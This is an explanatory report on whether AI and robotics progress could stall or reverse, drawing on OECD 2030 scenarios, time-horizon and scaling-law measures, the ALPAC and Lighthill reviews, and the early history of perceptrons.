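# Whether progress in AI and robotics could stall or reverse: past booms and busts, the present boom, and the effects of narrow AI

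## What a plateau or a reversal would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, diagnosing a disease or driving a car. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, in both software and robots. More than once, governments and investors have put large sums into the field, lost patience and withdrawn much of the money. The present boom is based on large AI models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of text and other data. This boom is far larger than the earlier ones, and people are again asking whether progress could stall or even reverse.

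What counts as a plateau or a reversal depends on what "progress" means. Four things can rise or fall independently: what the best systems can do, how fast that improves, how much money and attention the field gets, and how widely people use the systems. The first two are easy to confuse, but improvement can stop while the best systems remain as capable as they have ever been. Money can disappear while a few researchers keep improving their programs. Use can keep growing for decades after a technology stops changing, as it spreads through firms, offices and households, a process called diffusion.

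OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from 2025, is a small example of ability rising while use fell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research to which more than 100 experts contributed, reports that the model improved on earlier ones about as much as researchers expected from its greater size, but that OpenAI still discontinued it. Price was probably part of the reason. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives its price as $150 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $10 for the older GPT-4o. Users did not prefer GPT-4.5 in the rankings of a public comparison site.

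### Terms

A *plateau* is a period in which the best systems stop improving, or improve far more slowly than before. The systems retain their existing abilities, and people may keep finding new uses for them.

A *reversal* is a decline in money, researchers, systems in use or the abilities available to users. Users can lose an ability that still exists somewhere if a company withdraws a model, a regulator forbids its use, or the owner finds it too expensive to run. Researchers seldom lose the knowledge of how to do something once the papers are out and the program exists.

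An *AI winter*, a phrase from the 1980s, is a period in which funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply and stay low for years. Every winter is therefore a reversal in funding and interest, but a short reversal, such as a bad year on the stock market followed by a recovery, is not a winter. A winter also doesn't have to be a plateau, because AI's abilities may keep improving slowly with very little funding.

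*Narrow AI* means a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or ranking search results. *General AI* means a system that could do most intellectual work a person can do, including work it was not built for. Today's large AI models fit neither description well. Bengio and colleagues call them "general-purpose AI" because they handle a wide variety of tasks, which is a weaker claim than calling them general AI. One of Hobbs and colleagues' definitions of artificial general intelligence is stricter than the one above, requiring human-level handling of physical objects as well as human-level thinking. A forecast of whether "general AI" will arrive by some year can depend entirely on which definition is used.

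A *physical system* is a machine that senses and acts in the world, such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car. This report treats physical systems separately because they face partly different obstacles. Hobbs and colleagues list a shortage of good data, poor performance in unfamiliar surroundings, weak causal reasoning and trouble with long sequences of actions.

### How researchers measure progress

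Money is the easiest of the four things to count. The usual figures are research grants, company revenue and capital spending. Capital spending is what firms spend on lasting equipment and buildings, here mostly chips and data centres. Ability is much harder to quantify, and people arguing about it often cite four technical measures.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Compute alone does not determine a model's ability, because developers also learn to get the same performance from fewer operations. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. If training compute levelled off, a plateau in ability would become more likely but not certain.

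A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. In its simplest form, with compute C alone, it looks like this:

error = E + A / C^b

E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and researchers estimate E, A and b from models they have already trained. The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent, and a hundred times the compute by about 21 per cent. Steady gains therefore need inputs to keep multiplying. Bengio and colleagues note that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. It is still a regularity in past data, though, and could break down at untested scales. It also concerns only prediction error, and a model might go on predicting text slightly better without becoming more useful to anyone.

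A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks. They then run the model on the same tasks, around eight times on each, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

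P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter, often by a lot: for the best systems of 2025, Bengio and colleagues give 2.5 hours at 50 per cent and 20 to 30 minutes at 80 per cent.

A horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, and the model may need only minutes. The tasks are also tidier than real jobs, with clear instructions and little need to coordinate with anyone. Most of the evidence concerns software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to self-driving and to operating a computer, but the data are mostly less robust. Gaps in the record prove little either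 way, since METR warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models entirely.

A *combined capability index* puts the results of many tests on one scale. Statisticians commonly give each test a difficulty and each system an ability, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. When systems approach full marks on a single test, their scores flatten, which looks like a plateau even if the systems are still improving. An index can still capture that improvement because it includes harder tests. But a single number obscures uneven progress, so a system that improves in mathematics but not in handling objects may simply appear to improve. The OECD avoids this by keeping nine separate scales, from language to robotic intelligence, each running from 1 to 5, with 5 for roughly human performance.

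### Four scenarios for 2030

The OECD developed four paths that AI could take to 2030. Bengio and colleagues set them out, and Hobbs and colleagues describe them at greater length.

If *progress stalls*, the systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025. They quickly do things that take people hours, but they still make up facts and need detailed instructions and checking. For this to happen, existing methods would have to hit a limit after 2025: larger training runs stop producing large improvements, computing resources run short, investment drops sharply, or no major new method is found. Passenger aircraft speeds followed a similar pattern, climbing quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelling off at about 500 knots.

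If *progress slows*, systems become useful assistants that can operate a computer, remember what matters and correct some of their own mistakes. Larger training runs still help, but less than before, and investors become less willing to pay for the next one as returns fall. Antibiotic discovery followed a similar pattern, with a run of discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s and then a slowdown once chemists had used up the easy finds.

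If *progress continues*, AI systems carry out many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month. Compute and data keep growing and hit no hard limit before 2030, and developers overcome some of the systems' present weaknesses, such as their inability to keep learning after release. This scenario is compared to Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years.

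If *progress accelerates*, AI systems match or surpass people in cognitive work, partly because AI contributes more and more to building its successors. The precedent is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

Hobbs and colleagues also quantify each scenario, starting from time horizons that METR estimated in 2025 and varying only the doubling time. The task lengths below are 50% horizons for mid-2030, except the driving figures, which are how long a car goes without human intervention. The last column gives each scenario's score out of 5, which is the same for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

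| Scenario | Assumption | Software | Driving | Simulated robot arm | Physical scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Horizon stops at twice its 2025 length | 4 hours | 3 hours | 3 minutes | 2 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 10 hours | 1 hour | 2 |
| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | 1 day | 2 days | 3 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | over 1 month | 1 day | over 1 month | 4 |

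Days here are 24 hours long, so the one-month cap is 43,830 minutes, or about four months of full-time work for a person.

Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the results in this table. Software horizons were doubling about every seven months, so in the slowing scenario the next two doublings take roughly nine and then twelve months. In the accelerating scenario each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, so the next two take 6.3 and 5.7 months. Infinitely many such doublings would fit into 63 months, after which the formula gives an infinite horizon, which no real system will reach. The paper calls the 10 per cent figure "relatively arbitrary", and says that the scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30 per cent and in 2034 at 3 per cent.

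In the "progress slows" scenario, the outlook is weakest for physical tasks, which Bengio and colleagues expect AI systems to handle only in limited, controlled environments such as factories and laboratories. On the OECD scales, language rises from 3 to 4, and problem solving and social interaction rise from 2 to 3, while both physical scores stay at 2. Robots manage longer and more complicated jobs in simulation but struggle to transfer the skill to real surroundings, so the table's one-hour figure for a simulated arm is not a reason to expect a robot to do an hour of housework. Hobbs and colleagues allow for surprises in both directions. In one variant of slow progress, new methods let simple robots cope with clutter and changing light. In a variant of continued progress, physical ability stays at 2 while digital ability advances rapidly, so robotics could plateau during a software boom.

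Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to these paths. The nine specialists they interviewed mostly described a 2030 somewhere between slowing and continuing, though with low confidence. Yoshua Bengio was one of the nine, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation. Hobbs and colleagues also give a good reason to doubt a complete standstill: methods are likely to improve somewhat over five years even if larger models disappoint. Their evidence ends in October 2025. METR's measurements from 2026 are already above the four hours that the stalled scenario allows for software, so a plateau that began now would be a higher one. These measurements don't make a plateau less possible, because progress could run fast until 2027 and then stop.

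More importantly, none of the four scenarios is a reversal. Even when progress stalls, systems keep their abilities and continue to spread, and a fall in investment appears only as one possible cause of the stall. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* doesn't include a reversal either. In its five futures, progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Anyone who wants to know what happens when money, people or working systems disappear has to look at past cases.

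### Questions for the cases

1. Which of ability, pace, money and use fell, and which kept rising?
2. What started the decline: a technical limit, an unfavourable official review, customers who did not get what they had paid for, or a deliberate decision to slow down?
3. How long did it last, and what ended it?
4. What became of systems already at work when the money left?
5. Did cars and robots fare worse than software, and was the physical world itself to blame, or cost and law?
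6. How closely do the older cases resemble the present boom? A base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, is worth little if the cases are not comparable.
7. If general AI never came, how much could narrow systems already in use still change a society?

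## Two official reviews that cut funding: ALPAC in 1966 and Lighthill in 1973

Machine translation was the first large branch of AI to lose most of its government money. It had started with a successful demonstration in New York on 7 January 1954, when researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The system used only 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the researchers had chosen the sixty or so sentences in advance. Léon Dostert of Georgetown suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, which all had Russian documents to translate, funded machine translation for about a decade.

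The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work on machine translation full time, explained in 1960 why he expected the effort to fail. In his example, a child called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story continues: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a playpen. An English reader picks the playpen at once, because a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. A program could not work this out from grammar and a dictionary. It would have to know the usual sizes of things, and an endless number of other facts to translate other sentences.

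Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to try to give a machine all that knowledge, and he concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible. He was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he assumed that people would have to write the facts down one at a time. Today's large AI models pick up such facts from text and usually translate his sentence correctly.

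### What ALPAC compared

The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964 at the agencies' request, with John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chair. The committee published its report, *Language and Machines*, in November 1966. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the committee first considered two possible reasons to fund machine translation: that it was challenging research relevant to the agencies' work, or that it would soon save money or meet a practical need. It accepted only the second reason, and it looked only at Russian documents that the US government wanted in English.

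The committee found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. The committee also suspected that the government was translating too much, since by one estimate American journals would have accepted only 20 to 30 per cent of the Russian articles in some fields.

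The committee then compared machines with people on three counts:

- *Speed.* The fastest human service took 15 days for 50 pages. Documents that the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division sent to outside contractors took at least 65 days. Those that went through its own translation machine took 109, mostly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for printing.
- *Cost.* Agencies paid human translators between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words. Uncorrected machine output was cheaper to produce but slower to read.
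- *Quality.* The psychologist John Carroll ran an experiment in which people rated human and machine translations. The committee concluded that readers could make out most of the raw machine text, but that it was sometimes misleading or wrong.

The cost comparison depended on how many people would read a document. The government pays for a human translation once, but every reader of a bad translation loses time that also costs money. If a machine saves S dollars on producing a document and each of n readers then loses r dollars' worth of time, the machine is cheaper only while n × r is less than S. The committee assumed that raw machine output took twice as long to read and put the break-even point at about 20 readers.

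The committee didn't think correcting the output by hand made the machines useful either, though its evidence on this was mixed. Of 22 translators who tried it, eight found correcting harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier, and six found it about the same. Hutchins points out that the committee quoted one of the unhappy translators at length. The committee also defined machine translation as producing useful text without any human translation or editing (Pierce, 1965), so a machine that did most of the work for a human editor still counted as a failure.

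Hutchins also objects to how the committee compared old and new results. It printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside samples from four systems of the mid-1960s, and remarked that the older ones were easier to read. But the 1954 program only had to handle sentences its makers had picked, while the later systems were working on ordinary scientific text that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still prototypes. The comparison is unfair to the later systems, but it does show how little the 1954 demonstration had proved. Pierce drew that lesson himself when he wrote that small experiments with miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive".

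### What happened to the money, and to the machines

The committee recommended better ways of evaluating translations, faster production, and dictionaries and other aids for human translators. It didn't advise the government to stop all research on language and computers, and in a separate statement Pierce asked the National Science Foundation to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, on a fairly large scale. But readers took from the report the finding that there was no prospect of useful machine translation. By Hutchins's account, substantial US funding stopped for some twenty years, and people kept quiet about their interest in the subject. The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on the field over the previous ten years. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is nearer the truth, because the larger figure included computer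 equipment and loosely related research.

ALPAC sped up a decline that had already begun and made it much harder to reverse. Projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown's received no funding after 1963. A few projects continued for years after the report, including Wayne State University's, which lasted until 1972, and the University of Texas's, which lasted until 1975. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, listed Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the small number of American institutions that still had projects.

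Existing machine translation systems remained in use. Georgetown had installed its system at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a laboratory in Italy run by Euratom, the European atomic energy body. The output was poor, but Hutchins (2014) notes that it satisfied many people who needed information quickly. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, kept developing his own program, which became Systran. The US Air Force and later the European Commission used it.

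Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes how research revived in the 1980s, with new methods and the first sizable operational systems. Developers also built tools for professional translators and later, according to Hutchins's *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, systems for email and web pages, where rough output is often good enough. Free web translation reached a mass public in 1997, when the search engine AltaVista offered Systran's program. Google followed in 2006 with a system that learned from large collections of translated text, and it switched to neural networks in 2016. Half a century after ALPAC, people were using machine translation every day, mostly as unedited text, a use the committee had ruled out. Readers put up with it because it is immediate and free.

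### What AI researchers had promised

Researchers in other parts of AI had promised much more than translation. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first programs that proved theorems, forecast that machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. He expected them to match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within ten years. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) also describes the workforce Simon predicted, with fewer scientists and executives and more mahouts (elephant drivers) and wheelbarrow pushers, which implied that physical work would be the last to be automated.

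Both deadlines, 1970 and 1985, passed without the predicted advances. Simon was an established researcher who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1975. His forecast set the standard by which others judged the field. A program that played decent chess was an achievement in 1970, but it fell far short of a machine that could replace any employee.

### Lighthill's three categories

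In Britain, the Science Research Council paid for most university research of this kind, and by 1971 it was getting more and more requests for money. The largest group was at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing, had directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception since 1966. Michie's group was building Freddy, a robot that viewed objects on a table through television cameras and picked them up with a mechanical hand. A later version could sort a heap of wooden parts and assemble a toy car. The group also wanted a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most US laboratories used.

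According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), the psychologist Richard Gregory left the department in 1970, and those who remained quarrelled over administrative work and access to computers. The university considered creating a separate department for the group led by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to studying the brain.

The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician with no background in AI, for a personal view of the field. He worked on it for 39 full days over two months, for £491.40 in expenses, and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey with four replies in 1973, in a volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

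Lighthill divided the field by purpose:

- *Category A, advanced automation*, means getting machines to do particular jobs that people do, such as reading print, translating, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical.
- *Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system*, means using computer models to test theories about the brain and the mind.
- *Category B*, which stands for both "bridge" and "building robots", means making machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job or explaining a brain. Lighthill included not only machines with hands and cameras but also programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks.

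Lighthill thought categories A (automation) and C (brain models) were worthwhile, though disappointing. He thought category B, the bridge between them, had failed, and since nothing else joined A to C, he doubted that AI was a single field. He expected that over the next 25 years automation would merge with engineering, the brain models would merge with psychology and biology, and the bridge work would lose prestige and then funding.

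Lighthill reported that general methods of automation kept doing worse than specialised ones. Programs worked when programmers built in a great deal of knowledge about one subject, as in Dendral, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Conventional engineering often worked better still. A British company had used it to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, which the authorities certified only after being convinced that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Robots had done worst. According to Lighthill, telling everyday objects apart took them large amounts of computer time, and engineers were struggling to give machines the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn.

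### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill thought the underlying cause of these disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, the extremely fast growth in the number of combinations as a problem gets bigger. A thousand facts form about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. A program that has to work out which facts are relevant to each other soon has far too many groups to try.

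The same thing happens when a program plans a series of actions. If a robot can do any of b things at each step and a job takes d steps, there are b^d possible sequences (b multiplied by itself d times). The table assumes a computer that checks a million sequences a second, which is generous for 1973.

| Steps | Sequences with 10 choices per step | Time | Sequences with 3 choices per step | Time |
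|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 243 | almost none |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |

Faster computers barely help. With ten choices at each step, a machine a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further ahead in the same time. Ignoring most of the choices helps much more, as the last two columns show. A rule of thumb for doing this is called a heuristic. If a heuristic narrows every ten actions to three promising ones, the twenty-step problem shrinks from millions of years to an hour, but the heuristic may exclude the right answer.

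Lighthill knew about heuristics, but he objected that people had to supply them. In his view, a chess program did well because its programmers had told it what a good position looks like, so the intelligence was theirs, and they would have to repeat the work for every new subject. He applied the same reasoning to a program by Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that many researchers regarded as a breakthrough. It could converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill greatly admired it, but it needed a large computer to talk slowly about a tiny world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to make it fail in any larger one.

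Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex who wrote the longest reply, accepted the arithmetic. He answered that researchers had known about it for years and that the interesting scientific question was how to avoid searching everything. Because nobody could yet say how far heuristics would go, he called it "almost an act of faith" to declare large problems out of reach. His argument is the better one, because b^d counts the work of a program that tries everything and doesn't limit one that has learned where to look. But it doesn't show that anyone in 1973 knew how to build such a program, and Sutherland admitted that nobody could yet get a program to invent its own heuristics.

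Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the year 2000, and he was right that no general system would learn to handle a large body of knowledge by itself before then. His predictions about narrow AI were less accurate. Machine reading of handwriting seemed to him completely out of reach, but by the late 1990s machines were reading handwriting on cheques and postal addresses. Chess programs played like good club amateurs in his day, but one beat the world champion in 1997, largely through searching, with heuristics and much faster hardware.

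### The replies and the televised debate

Those who replied to Lighthill disagreed with each other almost as much as with him. Sutherland wanted B to stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He argued that most of the useful new ideas and programming languages had come from there, and that without it A and C would run short of ideas and trained people. He also made the best case for robots, arguing that builders discover which problems they have overlooked only when a machine takes its input straight from the world. Nobody had realised how messy real images were until researchers pointed cameras at real objects. Yet Sutherland thought that much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once.

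Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly agreed with Lighthill. He called "artificial intelligence" a rather pernicious label for a mixed bunch of activities, and said the council should neither favour nor punish them as a group. Longuet-Higgins, from Michie's own department, also agreed with Lighthill on most points. He thought the work's main value lay in precise theories of the mind, and proposed calling it "cognitive science".

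Michie complained that Lighthill had read the work of the leading American researchers but never asked for their opinions. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which are test equipment. He argued that aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of birds. AI needed a similar theory, he said, and was only beginning to develop one. He then asked for the American computer.

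The argument reached television in mid-1973, when the BBC staged a debate at the Royal Institution in London on whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Lighthill faced Michie, Gregory and John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories left out what AI researchers mainly did or ought to do, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver was a person, an animal or a machine.

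McCarthy's answer to Lighthill's example of automatic landing is still useful for thinking about physical systems. He wrote that conventional engineering worked because the aircraft had radio signals to follow and a straight, cleared runway. Landing on an unmarked dirt strip, with potholes and perhaps cows on it, would need AI. Driving a car in ordinary surroundings would be even harder, and the techniques for it were "not nearly ready". Lighthill's example showed that engineers can avoid the need for intelligence by simplifying the machine's surroundings, but they can't always do that.

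McCarthy also criticised other AI researchers. He thought too many of them got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked, while others announced general methods that they said would soon solve everything. He was too optimistic about timing himself, and lost a £250 bet that a program would play chess above amateur level by 1978.

### The outcome in Britain

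Bushell recounts that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex in 1974, Freddy's development ended within a few years, and Michie never regained his former position. The editors of an online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describe a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Some research continued throughout, mainly at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. In September 1982 the council held a meeting to plan a new effort, which became part of the Alvey Programme, a national scheme for computing research.

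It is hard to say how far Lighthill's arguments caused this, because he was not working in isolation. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) draws on the private papers of Lighthill and Michie to show that the council had steered this apparently independent review before it began. Agar also traces the criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Category B would fall short of that principle almost by definition. Lighthill may also have taken his map of the field from Michie, who had drawn two areas similar to Lighthill's, joined by a bridge marked with a question mark, in a mid-1960s report for the same council.

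Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. Evidence of a steer does not establish that much, and the council did print four replies, two of them hostile. But in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill told the head of the research council that his report had allowed AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines. Disputes over one department and one expensive computer clearly affected the outcome, as did the field's technical record.

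### Was there a first AI winter?

Popular histories often combine these events into a "first AI winter" from 1974 to 1980, triggered by Lighthill's report. The best evidence for such a winter comes from the United States, where the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. In the 1960s, its officials gave large sums to a few laboratories, mainly at MIT and Stanford, without holding formal competitions or asking for specific results. The laboratories lost this freedom in the 1970s.

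Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, as section 203 of the military authorization act for the following year. It barred the Department of Defense from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. In 1970 Congress relaxed the rule to require only a potential relationship, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA in March 1972. Haigh dates the law to 1973 and connects it with the change of name, and others also give 1973. That year probably fits the change in how the agency worked better than it fits the law. Officials tightened their control over several years, and George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, pressed AI researchers hard to say what the military would get for its money.

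From 1966, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) used ARPA money to build Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera that could plan a route between rooms and push blocks around. The project ended when its funding stopped in 1972. The American cuts came from a political argument about the military's influence on universities during the Vietnam War, and they affected other sciences as well. Lighthill's report can't explain the end of Shakey, since it was not yet public when the money stopped. The end of the project was a loss for robotics, and American researchers had reason to worry about further losses. According to Agar, Nils Nilsson of SRI and ten colleagues wrote to the head of the British council in May 1973, and Charles Rosen of SRI wrote two weeks later.

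Haigh uses membership figures to argue against the idea of a general winter. SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew by roughly 19 per cent a year before Lighthill's report and 23 per cent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, by which time one in every eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and American researchers founded a national association in 1979. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. Haigh adds in his slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, that seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977.

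These figures measure interest much better than funding. Joining a society costs little, so SIGART's membership in 1977 doesn't show whether Stanford could afford another robot. Haigh allows that the famous laboratories may have suffered, and suggests that their members, who wrote the memoirs and gave the speeches, presented their own bad years as the whole field's. He gives no yearly totals for AI grants, so a fall in overall American funding remains possible.

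Machine translation in the United States went through a winter after 1966, with funding and interest low for years. Basic AI research in Britain more or less went through one too, between 1973 and 1982. The field as a whole did not have a winter in this period, because interest in it grew faster than before. Neural networks had a separate slump, which people often blame on the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Haigh calls the collapse of the late 1980s the real AI winter.

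## Neural networks, abandoned and revived, 1958 to 2012

Today's large AI models are neural networks, a method that most AI researchers had given up on by the end of the 1960s. A neural network consists of simple units that add up numbers from other units and pass on a result. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the network gives the right answers to a set of examples, without anyone writing rules for it. Researchers returned to the method in the 1980s, lost interest again in the 1990s, and came back in large numbers after 2012.

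### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, published a design for a learning network called the perceptron in 1958. His team then built one, the Mark I, which filled a room. Olazaran (1991), whose *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* draws on interviews with many researchers in the field, reports that it had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight output units. Each association unit had fixed connections, mostly random, to at most 40 sensors. Only the weights between the association units and the outputs could change, and small motors turned the dials that set them. Researchers call this a single-layer perceptron because it has only one layer of adjustable weights.

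An output unit multiplies each input v by its weight w, adds up the results, and fires (gives a 1) if the sum reaches a threshold θ. After each example, the learning rule changes every weight like this:

change in w = η × (t − o) × v

Here t is the correct output, o is the actual output, and η sets the size of the step. If the output is right, the weights don't change. Suppose two active inputs have weights of 0.2 and 0.4 and the threshold is 1. The sum is 0.6, so the unit does not fire. If it should have fired, a step of 0.25 raises the weights to 0.45 and 0.65, the sum becomes 1.1, and the unit fires.

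Rosenblatt proved that this rule always finds suitable weights in a finite number of steps if they exist. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) reproduces Albert Novikoff's 1962 proof that the number of mistakes is at most (R/γ)². Here R is the length of the longest input vector and γ is the gap between the dividing line and the nearest example, so halving the gap quadruples the limit.

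The US Office of Naval Research paid for the project and announced it to the press in 1958. One Oklahoma newspaper ran a headline about a Frankenstein monster. Rosenblatt disliked the coverage, and his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems. For example, a simple perceptron that had learned to recognise a square on the left of its field of view could not recognise the same square on the right, because it responded to which sensors were lit rather than to the shape.

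### XOR and parity

The best-known weakness of the single-layer perceptron is that it cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), a simple function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Inputs | XOR | Condition for a single unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
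| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

A single unit would have to meet all four conditions in the table at once. The top row requires θ to be positive. Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ, which is more than θ, but the bottom row requires w₁ + w₂ to be less than θ. No weights can satisfy both requirements, so no amount of training helps. On a graph of the four inputs, no straight line separates those that should give 1 from those that should give 0, and a single unit can get at most three of the four right.

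One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output unit. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. The last three columns of the table show that the network gets all four cases right. Both the problem and the remedy were already known in 1969. Olazaran cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and suggested adding layers.

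Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved much more general results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). One concerned parity, which is whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. (XOR is parity for two points.) An ordinary computer program can compute parity by counting the points, but they proved that a perceptron can do so only if at least one association unit is connected to every point in the image. On the Mark I, that unit would have needed 400 connections instead of 40. They also showed that to tell whether a figure on a 100-by-100 grid is all in one piece, a perceptron needs units connected to many hundreds of points. The perceptron was appealing because it combined many small local observations, and a unit that needs the whole image defeats that purpose.

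David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. That was a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but it didn't help anyone who wanted a useful machine.

These proofs applied only to networks with one layer of trainable weights. For networks with several, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Researchers knew that hidden units could compute XOR, but they didn't know how to train them. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct one, but the examples give correct outputs only for the final units, and nobody can say in advance what a hidden unit should do.

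### Did the book end the funding?

According to the popular account, *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks. Minsky encouraged this view in 1981, when he told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that the book had put a stop to them. Papert later admitted that part of his and Minsky's motive was to stop people wasting money and effort on such networks. In *One AI or Many?*, available on the website Daily Papert, he retold the dispute as a fairy tale in which two sister sciences compete for the Defense Department's money and one tries to have the other killed.

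The dates in Olazaran's thesis don't fit this story, because two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks years before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried to train networks with two layers of adjustable weights, failed, and had moved to other work by about 1966. Around the same time, the group at SRI ran out of money for its neural network machine, Minos. It hired a former student of Minsky's to teach its members the programming language of symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules, and turned to building Shakey.

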